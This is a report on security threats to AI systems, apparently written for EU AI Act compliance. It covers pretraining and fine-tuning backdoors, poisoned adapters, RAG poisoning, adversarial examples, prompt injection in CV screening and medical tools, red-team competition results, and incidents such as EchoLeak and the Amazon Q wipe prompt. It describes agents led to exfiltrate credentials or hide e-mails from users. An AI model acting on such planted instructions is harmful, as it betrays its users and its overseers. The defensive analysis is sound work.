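If attackers need only a fixed number of corrupted documents, training on more text does not make large models safer, as it would if attackers had to corrupt a fixed share of the data. A larger training set only gives them more places to insert those documents.

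The difference also matters to anyone who checks data by reading a random sample. If a share *s* of the documents is poisoned and the checker reads *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. When *s* is 0.1%, reading 3,000 documents gives a 95% chance, however large the collection is. If the 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, the share is about one in a million. Reading 3,000 documents then gives a 0.3% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires reading about 3.1 million. If the collection doubles in size and still contains 250 poisoned documents, the necessary sample doubles too.

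Even this assumes that the checker can recognise a poisoned document by reading it, which is easy if the poison is gibberish but not if it is plausible prose. A clean sample is therefore almost no evidence that a web-scale collection is free of poison. A provider learns more by asking where the data came from and who could have added to it or changed it.

The number 250 does not necessarily apply to other backdoors, however. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor outlasts the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through both stages of training. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands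 on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script chosen by the attacker.

When poisoned data made up 0.1% of the pre-training data and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts. The two smaller models did so for 51.9% and 13.1%, so the rate rose with model size. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. This is reasonable for an agent that will encounter the trigger many times, but the rate for a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was an odd string of characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

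They also tried the unusual string with just 2,500 poisoned documents, and the rate fell to 1.4% in a single training run. They used ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, and a similar number of tokens, but got a much weaker effect. The amount of poisoned data needed evidently depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows, and nobody has yet worked out how.

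Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning, since at the largest size the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### Could an attacker get the documents in?

In these experiments the researchers poison the data themselves. This lets them vary the amount of poisoned data while holding everything else fixed, so they can show that an attack is possible and how strong it is. These experiments can't show how often anyone attempts such an attack, or whether the poisoned data would have reached a given provider's training set.

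Early work on that second question focused on well-known sources. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Souly and colleagues estimated that this would poison about 0.27% of a widely used training collection. But most pre-training text comes from the rest of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely an attacker would be to succeed by posting comments on ordinary web pages.

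The researchers measured each stage a poisoned web comment must pass to reach the training data. Of 181,857 pages from a large public web crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced those comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages, 71.9% survived the software that extracts plain text. Of these, 5.5% passed a developer's filters for spam-like patterns, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000, which is feasible for automated spam. Advertisements did not work as a route because their content is missing from the version of the page that the crawler saves.

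The estimate is rough. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues never posted to live websites, so they could not measure how many sites would have blocked the comments. They also tested only one set of filters. Their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, whereas the documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues were far longer, so it is unclear whether 250 pages with a short comment each would have the same effect.

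In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, and larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning examples may correct a general bias but not a triggered response, because they never contain the trigger. This is a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways.

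### Fine-tuning data and adapters

A provider has far more control over its fine-tuning data than over its pre-training data, but an attacker also needs fewer poisoned examples to corrupt it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

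Some providers skip this training and download an adapter, a small file of parameter changes that specialises an existing model for a task. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, built adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injection. The provider of a CV tool might well install this kind of filter. Lelle started with 546 clean training examples, added injections that began with a trigger phrase and were labelled "benign", and measured how many triggered attacks the filter let through.

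| Poisoned examples added | Triggered attacks let through | Accuracy on ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

The rows for 15 and 20 are averages over three training runs, and the others come from single runs. With only 116 test prompts, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy is about one prompt, so the last column shows essentially no change. The model in this experiment had 1.5 billion parameters. In a version with 7 billion, five poisoned examples let 58% of triggered attacks through.

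A provider who installed the last of these adapters would have a filter that passed its tests and stopped other people's attacks, but let through attacks from anyone who knew the phrase.

Sampling works better at this scale. Suppose the CV tool's provider fine-tunes on 20,000 past hiring decisions and someone has doctored 25 of them. A random check of 500 records has a 47% chance of including at least one, and a check of about 2,300 has a 95% chance. Reading all 20,000 would be tedious but possible. Recognising a doctored decision is harder, because a high score for a weak candidate might just reflect a recruiter's odd judgement.

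### From a tampered model to the finished system

A provider who fine-tunes a downloaded model starts from its parameters and adjusts them in small steps, so behaviour that the new examples don't counteract tends to remain. Behaviour trained into an adapter carries over more directly, because the adapter's changes are added to the model's parameters whenever the system runs.

An attacker can tamper with a model without altering its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment in which researchers altered 1.1% of a model's parameters to insert false biomedical facts. They checked 1,025 such facts. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. This is model poisoning under Article 15(5), and inspecting the training data would not have revealed it.

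Would a provider's own training remove a backdoor? Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for what one step of clean training does to it:

L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η G_b · G_c

Here L_b is the model's loss on the backdoor behaviour, so a low value means a strong backdoor. G_b is the gradient of that loss, and G_c is the gradient of the clean training loss. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, L_b rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor barely changes. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The formula is an approximation for a single training step, and the directions can change over thousands of steps.

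Zhan and colleagues then ran the experiment on agents that repair software. They planted a backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in a code file, the agent would upload a file of passwords and keys to an outside server. The backdoor worked in all 100 test cases. They then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean examples followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for solving tasks.

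Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models, listed in order of size. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure is based on 100 cases, so one-point changes are not meaningful.

Even the lowest of these rates could be useful to an attacker. If a backdoor in the CV tool worked 7% of the time and the attempts were independent, an attacker who submitted ten applications would have about an even chance of triggering it at least once.

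An attacker can also prepare a backdoor for the developer's later training. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models a little further before handing them over, to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with clean training. They used none of the developer's data, but they knew what kind of task the developer had in mind. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate was then 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. On the largest model, it was 37% and 36%.

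In other experiments, the extent to which backdoors survived clean fine-tuning varied widely. In *Malice in Agentland (2025)*, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% on one set of agent tasks and at 100% on another after training on thousands of clean examples. *MetaBackdoor (2026)* describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions. Its success rate fell to about 40% after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of classifying news articles. The resulting classifier was 91.55% accurate, against 91.68% for one built on a clean model. In *Thought-Transfer (2026)*, which concerns models that reason step by step, further clean fine-tuning only reduced the success rate from 81% to 80%. These experiments used different triggers, tasks and amounts of clean training, so they don't show which of these factors makes a backdoor last. A provider who fine-tunes a downloaded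 model should not assume that this has removed any backdoor.

Tampering sometimes leaves visible damage. The largest model used by Zhan and colleagues solved 101 of 300 software problems before they planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. A provider who compared the downloaded model's scores with those of the original publisher would notice the drop. But this comparison helps only against clumsy attackers, and only if there is an untampered original.

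### Documents the system looks up

In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design, a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Poisoning that collection does not change the model's parameters, so it fits better under adversarial examples in Article 15(5) than under data poisoning.

A handful of false texts can also be enough to manipulate a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, added five false texts per target question to a collection of about 2.7 million, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. Many real systems also cut documents into short chunks and use a second model to re-rank the search results, which their test system did not. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added both steps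 and found that the same attack's success rate fell from 88% to 13% with GPT-4o as the model. They then designed an attack that accounted for chunking and re-ranking, and it succeeded 92% of the time.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested eight models against five attacks that each use a single false document of at most 100 words. The attacks' success depended heavily on the model, and no attack was the strongest everywhere. Each of the five defences tested let some attacks through in some settings. As in the training experiments, the false document was already in the collection when the test began.

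For the CV tool, the collection might hold notes on earlier applicants or a guide to the company's job grades, and the risk depends largely on who can edit these documents. A provider who finds a false document can delete it and rescore the candidates it affected. A poisoned model is harder to fix, because the provider has to return to a version from before the poisoning, if one exists, and retrain it.

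## Experiments on manipulated inputs

An attacker who cannot reach the training data or the model can still manipulate the model's inputs. Any job applicant can submit a document to a CV-screening tool, and other high-risk systems process scans or video that an outsider might alter. Researchers have measured how often such inputs change the result and found success rates from close to zero to above 90%, depending on the model, the task and what the attacker knows.

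### How small changes add up

Much of the research on adversarial examples concerns models that classify images. Such a model receives an image as a list of numbers, x. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer for x, δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖ measures their size. The limit ε keeps the changes small enough that a person would still answer y. Researchers often measure size by the largest change to any single number. Under that measure, an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.1 when ε is 0.1.

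Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight, adds up the results and accepts the input if the total is above zero. The weights average 0.01 in absolute size, and some are negative. An attacker who wants a rejection shifts every feature by 0.1, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each shift lowers the total by 0.001 on average, so together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. An input that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, so the model rejects it.

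Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight is exactly 0.01 in size, such changes typically move the total by about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03. A provider that tested this model with random noise, as it might under Article 15(4), would find it very stable, even though a deliberate attack moves the total about thirty times as far.

Neural networks are nonlinear, but they behave roughly linearly over small changes to their input. An attacker calculates gradients as in training, but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input in the direction that *raises* the loss.

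The formula fits text less well because an attacker cannot change a word by 0.1. An attacker who targets the CV tool instead adds, swaps or hides words, so ε limits how many words change or what a recruiter can see. A ranking of candidates also has no correct answer y, so a test has to measure whether the result changes. *ResumeShield* (2026), a set of tests for CV screening that covers nine ways of concealing text, counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changed, which is more useful than counting how often the hidden text reached the model.

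### What the attacker needs to know

The attack on the linear model required its weights. Attackers who have a model's parameters, known as white-box attackers, can directly compute the most damaging change to an input. Such access is realistic for the CV tool if its provider built it on a language model that anyone can download, although fine-tuning will have changed the parameters somewhat.

Black-box attackers can only send inputs and look at the outputs. If our linear model returns exact scores, they can still work out its weights. The attacker sends one input, then sends it again with a single feature slightly changed. Dividing the change in score by the change in the feature gives that feature's weight. After 1,001 queries, the attacker knows all 1,000 weights. Neural networks take far more queries and yield only estimates. A job applicant has even less information, since the only output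 may be a rejection e-mail three weeks later, but could perhaps sign up for a free trial of the same product.

An attacker who cannot query the target can design the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. This works if the two models give features similar weights. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for 750 of our 1,000 features, and all the weights are the same size. Then 750 shifts push the score the intended way and 250 push it back, for a net change of 0.5. That is half the effect of a white-box attack but about sixteen times that of random noise.

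Attacks designed on one model transfer much less reliably to real products than to other research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods of hiding traffic signs from cameras with printed stickers on four recent cars from top-selling brands. Carmakers do not publish their recognition models, so the researchers designed the stickers on two freely available substitutes. They tested 30 combinations of method, substitute, car and sign, three times each. Only two combinations worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6%.

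Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and in those cases the stickers worked every time. The method with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. A provider can therefore infer little about its own product from a published success rate, high or low.

Part of the explanation lies outside the model. Three of the four cars stored each sign they detected until they had driven past it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the camera might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden only 35% of the time. Storing signs also makes it easier to plant a false one. A fake sign with an independent 10% chance of being detected at each of ten moments would be stored 65% of the time.

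Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunshine, so the cameras probably had more time to spot each sign than they would on a road. Article 15 does not cover cars directly, but any system that combines several readings before it acts can likewise behave differently from its model.

### How confidentiality attacks help

Confidentiality attacks harm the people or companies whose information leaks. They can also give an attacker something to rehearse on.

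To copy a model, the attacker sends it many inputs, records the outputs and trains a second model to reproduce them. For our linear model, the 1,001 queries that reveal the weights also give the attacker a perfect copy. A copy of a large neural network is only approximate, but the attacker can test thousands of inputs on it without the tests appearing in the provider's logs, and then needs to send only the most successful one to the real system.

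An attacker targeting a language model may prefer to extract its system prompt, the provider's hidden instructions to the model. The CV tool's system prompt would probably contain the scoring criteria and the names of functions the model can call, such as the one that sends e-mail. An attacker who has this text can practise on a similar model given the same instructions. The security company Pangea ran a public contest in March 2025 in which more than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts to get past the safeguards of test systems. According to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025), about one attempt in ten got past basic safeguards, and participants extracted internal instructions, customer data and secrets placed in system prompts.

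Membership inference is less useful to an attacker who wants to change a system's output. Training lowers a model's loss on the examples it learns from, so an unusually low loss on one person's record suggests that the record was in the training data. The attacker learns, for example, that someone once applied to the company, but not how to change an applicant's ranking.

### Why language models follow text in a document

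Database software once had a similar weakness, because it would run commands that visitors typed into a web form. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately. A language model instead receives the provider's instructions, the recruiter's request and the text of the CV as one sequence of tokens, and computes each next word from all of them. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give outside content less authority, which makes a model less likely to follow an instruction in a CV but does not rule it out.

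In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide prompt injection methods into two groups. In the first, a person writes the text by hand, often to make it seem that the original task has finished and a new one has begun. In the second, software searches for text that minimises the model's loss on the answer the attacker wants. This second method adapts the gradient attack to words, and the resulting text often looks like nonsense to a human reader.

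If the model can only return a score, a successful injection produces a false score. Many systems also let the model call tools. Part of its output is then a request to the surrounding software, consisting of a function name and details, such as "send e-mail" with a recipient and an attachment. The injected text makes the model more likely to output such a request, which the software carries out with whatever permissions the provider has granted.

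### Hidden instructions in CVs

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested an attack on a system very close to our CV tool. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten invented applicants for a job in IT support. They added one sentence to one CV and measured how many places that CV rose, over 100 rounds with the CVs in random order. The sentence contained no new qualifications and either praised the candidate or instructed the model to prefer them.

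In some rounds, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In others, five applicants had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. The table shows the average gain from the direct instruction next to the largest possible average gain. For example, the weaker applicants in a mixed pool would normally rank sixth to tenth, or eighth on average, so their average gain can be at most seven places.

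| CV with the added instruction | Largest possible gain | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.5 places | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | 2 places | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | 7 places | 6.5 | 2.6 |

When the manipulated CV contained the direct instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 evidently ranked it at or near the top almost every time, however good the candidate was. Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality weaken the attack on average and that weaker candidates only occasionally overtake stronger ones. That conclusion fits the results for the sentence of praise, which lifted weaker candidates by 3.0 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and had no effect with GPT-4o-mini, but it does not fit the results for the direct instruction, at least with DeepSeek-V3.2.

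The advantage shrank when several applicants used the trick, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it almost disappeared once about 80% of them did. This gives employers little protection, because cheating is still rare. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs, and most of these were hidden keywords rather than instructions.

The experiment covered one job, one CV template and two short sentences. The researchers also gave the models plain text, whereas a real tool first has to convert a PDF, and hidden text might not survive the conversion.

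### Medical images and video

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four general-purpose models images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included CT scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. The researchers put an instruction to overlook the tumour in the written request, in the image itself or in another image shown just before. Across 594 attacks, the models missed far more tumours than they did without the instruction.

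| Model | Tumours missed without injection | Tumours missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny text, which a doctor could easily miss, worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text had much less effect on the two Claude models. All the images showed cancer, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of conspicuous tumours, so hospitals should not be using them for diagnosis.

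A later experiment involving some of the same researchers tested injections in both directions. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 clips of surgical video and eight tasks, such as detecting bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. A misleading caption shown throughout the clip cut the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 50%, and that of GPT-o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Captions shown only briefly did less harm. On ten clips without bleeding, a caption reporting bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%.

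The researchers also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. The captions made these intermediate answers worse too. A surgeon who read the model's reasoning would therefore have found false observations supporting the false conclusion, so the explanation would have been a weak safeguard.

To put a caption on the video, an attacker would have to break into the link between the endoscopy equipment and the model. Someone with that access could also cut or replace the picture, so securing the link is the obvious first fix. Text attacks on medical systems can require less access. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. Injected text led the models to recommend unsafe treatment in 94.4%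 of these conversations. In the most dangerous scenarios, which included giving thalidomide during pregnancy, the rate was 91.7%.

### Agents that can act

The medical and CV experiments used a few fixed attacks that the researchers wrote. Competitions involve many more people, who can adjust their attacks as they go. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the AI security company Gray Swan hosted in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents were based on 22 models and were tested in 44 simulated jobs.

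More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action (36.8% against 4.2%). The higher rate for indirect injections is a concern for tools that mainly read documents from unknown sources.

Gray Swan later ran a similar competition limited to indirect injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent e-mails. A marketing e-mail contains instructions that make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline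 as read and omit it from the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, since robustness correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation could have been due to chance.

The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others, depending on the model. No attack that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who does not know which model the CV tool uses would therefore do best to practise on the strongest one available. One family of near-identical texts, which presented the situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios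 and on nine models.

### Rates for current models

The best models have improved quickly since then. Gray Swan turned its 2025 competition into a benchmark on which most agents failed nearly every scenario within ten to 100 queries. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute later tested newer models on 19 of the benchmark's scenarios. According to the summary in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, the success rate of attacks on Claude Mythos Preview was 0.1% for a single attempt and still near zero after 100 attempts.

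A newer Gray Swan benchmark contains 1,130 indirect injections in 28 scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. Anthropic published the figures with Claude Opus 5 in the summer of 2026. They are cited here from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

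| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

In late 2026, Gray Swan began publishing independent results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Google models resisted indirect injection best. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and against Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.5%, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose parameters anyone can download, was compromised 94.3% of the time. Downloadable models appeal to companies that want to keep applicants' data on their own servers, so a provider could choose one for privacy and end up with a tool that an attacker could very probably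 compromise by trying 15 different hidden instructions.

Some of the apparent progress may be limited to known attacks. Gray Swan passes on attacks from its competitions to the laboratories concerned, which can train their models to resist them. A low success rate for these attacks does not guarantee a low rate for new ones. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target.

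Attack success rates also depend on the model's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. For browser use without additional safeguards, The Decoder reports a rate of 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the cheaper Sonnet 5, the reverse of their order in the table.

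Laboratories' own figures are even harder to compare, because each laboratory designs its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol as about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. The 3.77% is lower than the table's 20.0% for the same model at least partly because OpenAI reported an average per attack, while Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts.

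### Access, cost and repeated attempts

Tests seldom reproduce the conditions a real attacker faces. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants saw the full preceding conversation, knew exactly which action to trigger and could watch the agent respond. A job applicant has none of this without a confidentiality attack or an insider's help. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks. That seems too reassuring, because the rates are averages over all attempts, including those of beginners, and a small number of skilled participants accounted for a large share of the successes. A patient expert with the same information would presumably do better than average.

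Attackers can gain a further advantage by holding a conversation with the model. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco tested 15 models with single requests and with conversations in which the attacker reacted to each refusal. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single requests to 24.7% in conversations, and against Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1% to 73.3%. The rate against Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. A setting could matter as much as the choice of model, since switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. For the CV tool, these figures are more relevant to an intruder with a recruiter's login than to an applicant who uploads one file.

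Few tests report what an attack costs. The research organisation FAR.AI did so in July 2026 for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer most harmful requests in a category. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 without finding one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are for users seeking dangerous information, so they do not carry over to hidden text in CVs. Only the person who finds a method pays for the search, because other applicants can copy it for free once it is posted on a job-seekers' forum.

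Repeating an attack also takes little effort. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an input that failed once can succeed later without any change, as happened in the contest that BetaNews covered. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Using the one-attempt rate as p, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the reported rate, but 99% for 100, which is much too high.

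The shortfall probably arises because scenarios differ. Attacks succeed quickly in some and almost always fail in others, so further attempts are mostly made on the resistant ones. A published rate averages over both kinds, but the provider of the CV tool has only one system and needs to know which kind it is. The provider can find out only by attacking the tool repeatedly, with its actual system prompt in place and its e-mail function connected.

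The number of attempts the provider should allow for depends on the harm each success would cause. If 100 applicants a year hide instructions in their CVs and each has a 0.2% chance of success, the tool will produce a false ranking about once every five years. That may be tolerable, since each success displaces a few candidates for one job. If the same instructions could make the tool e-mail out every applicant's file, the chance of such a leak in a given year would be 18%.

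## Reported attacks and surveys of practice

Reports of real incidents give some evidence of how often people attack systems in use, which laboratory experiments do not show. Five reports from 2025 and 2026 concern an office assistant, a coding assistant, a software library, a chatbot and a cryptocurrency exchange's internal AI tool. None of these was a high-risk system, so Article 15(5) would not have covered them even if it had already applied. In at least three of the five incidents, gaining access did not require fooling a model.

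### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that searches a company's e-mails and documents and passes what it finds to a language model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 that a stranger could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee a single e-mail. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything.

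EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, describes the usual pattern. Planted instructions make the model collect private data and write it into a link to the attacker's server, which receives the data when somebody clicks the link. EchoLeak didn't need a click, but it had to get past several of Microsoft's safeguards. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, these included a classifier for injected instructions and a step that removes links.

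Microsoft finished fixing the Copilot flaw in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but that Microsoft said nobody had used it in a real attack. If Copilot had been a high-risk system, the flaw would still have mattered under Article 15(5), which requires resilience whether or not an attack has happened. For about four months between Aim Labs' report to Microsoft and the fix, anyone who discovered the same method could have used it.

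The weakness is AI-specific under Nolte and colleagues' replacement test, because an ordinary search function would have listed the e-mail without following the instructions in it. The way the data left is a more conventional problem. A CV tool that can send e-mail meets the three conditions that Willison says make such a theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

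### Tampered software: Amazon Q and LiteLLM

The Amazon Q extension, which adds an AI assistant to a popular code editor, had nearly one million installs when an outsider planted malicious code in it on 13 July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the system that builds the extension used an access token with inappropriately broad permissions. The outsider used this token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the build system automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

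JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes planted code designed to start Amazon's AI agent and give it a prompt asking for commands to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. AWS found that a syntax error by the attacker had stopped the code from running, which protected users who had installed the extension.

The weakness is conventional, although the attack looks like prompt injection because the attacker wrote instructions for a language model. If the extension had contained no AI, the same token would still have let the attacker insert ordinary commands that delete files.

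Three months later, AWS dealt with an AI-specific weakness in the same product. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responds to a researcher's blog posts about prompt injection in Amazon Q and another coding tool. If a developer asked the assistant to read a malicious file during a chat, commands could run without approval. Restricting the token would not have fixed this weakness, and the July attacker would still have got in even if the model had been better defended.

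LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download packages. They contained code that searched the user's machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to a web domain with a name similar to LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the probable cause to Trivy, a security scanner that the developers used when preparing releases. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier, and the developers believe that they used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM's packages.

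Users who had already fixed the library's version number did not receive the malicious code. Others received it without choosing LiteLLM, because another package they used depended on LiteLLM. One victim was Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor confirmed the breach to Fortune (2026). According to The Record, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, but TechInformed noted that Mercor had not confirmed that any data left its systems.

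LiteLLM is ordinary software, not a pre-trained component, so this was not model poisoning. If the CV tool's provider had installed the malicious version, the rankings would have stayed correct while the attacker collected the keys to the applicant database and the e-mail account. This theft alone arguably "alters" the tool's use, since the tool would now also be collecting keys for the attacker, though this is debatable. An alteration would be hard to dispute once the attacker used the keys to change a score or send out files.

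### The changes to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, regardless of what they had asked; one user had asked about a picture of a dog. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

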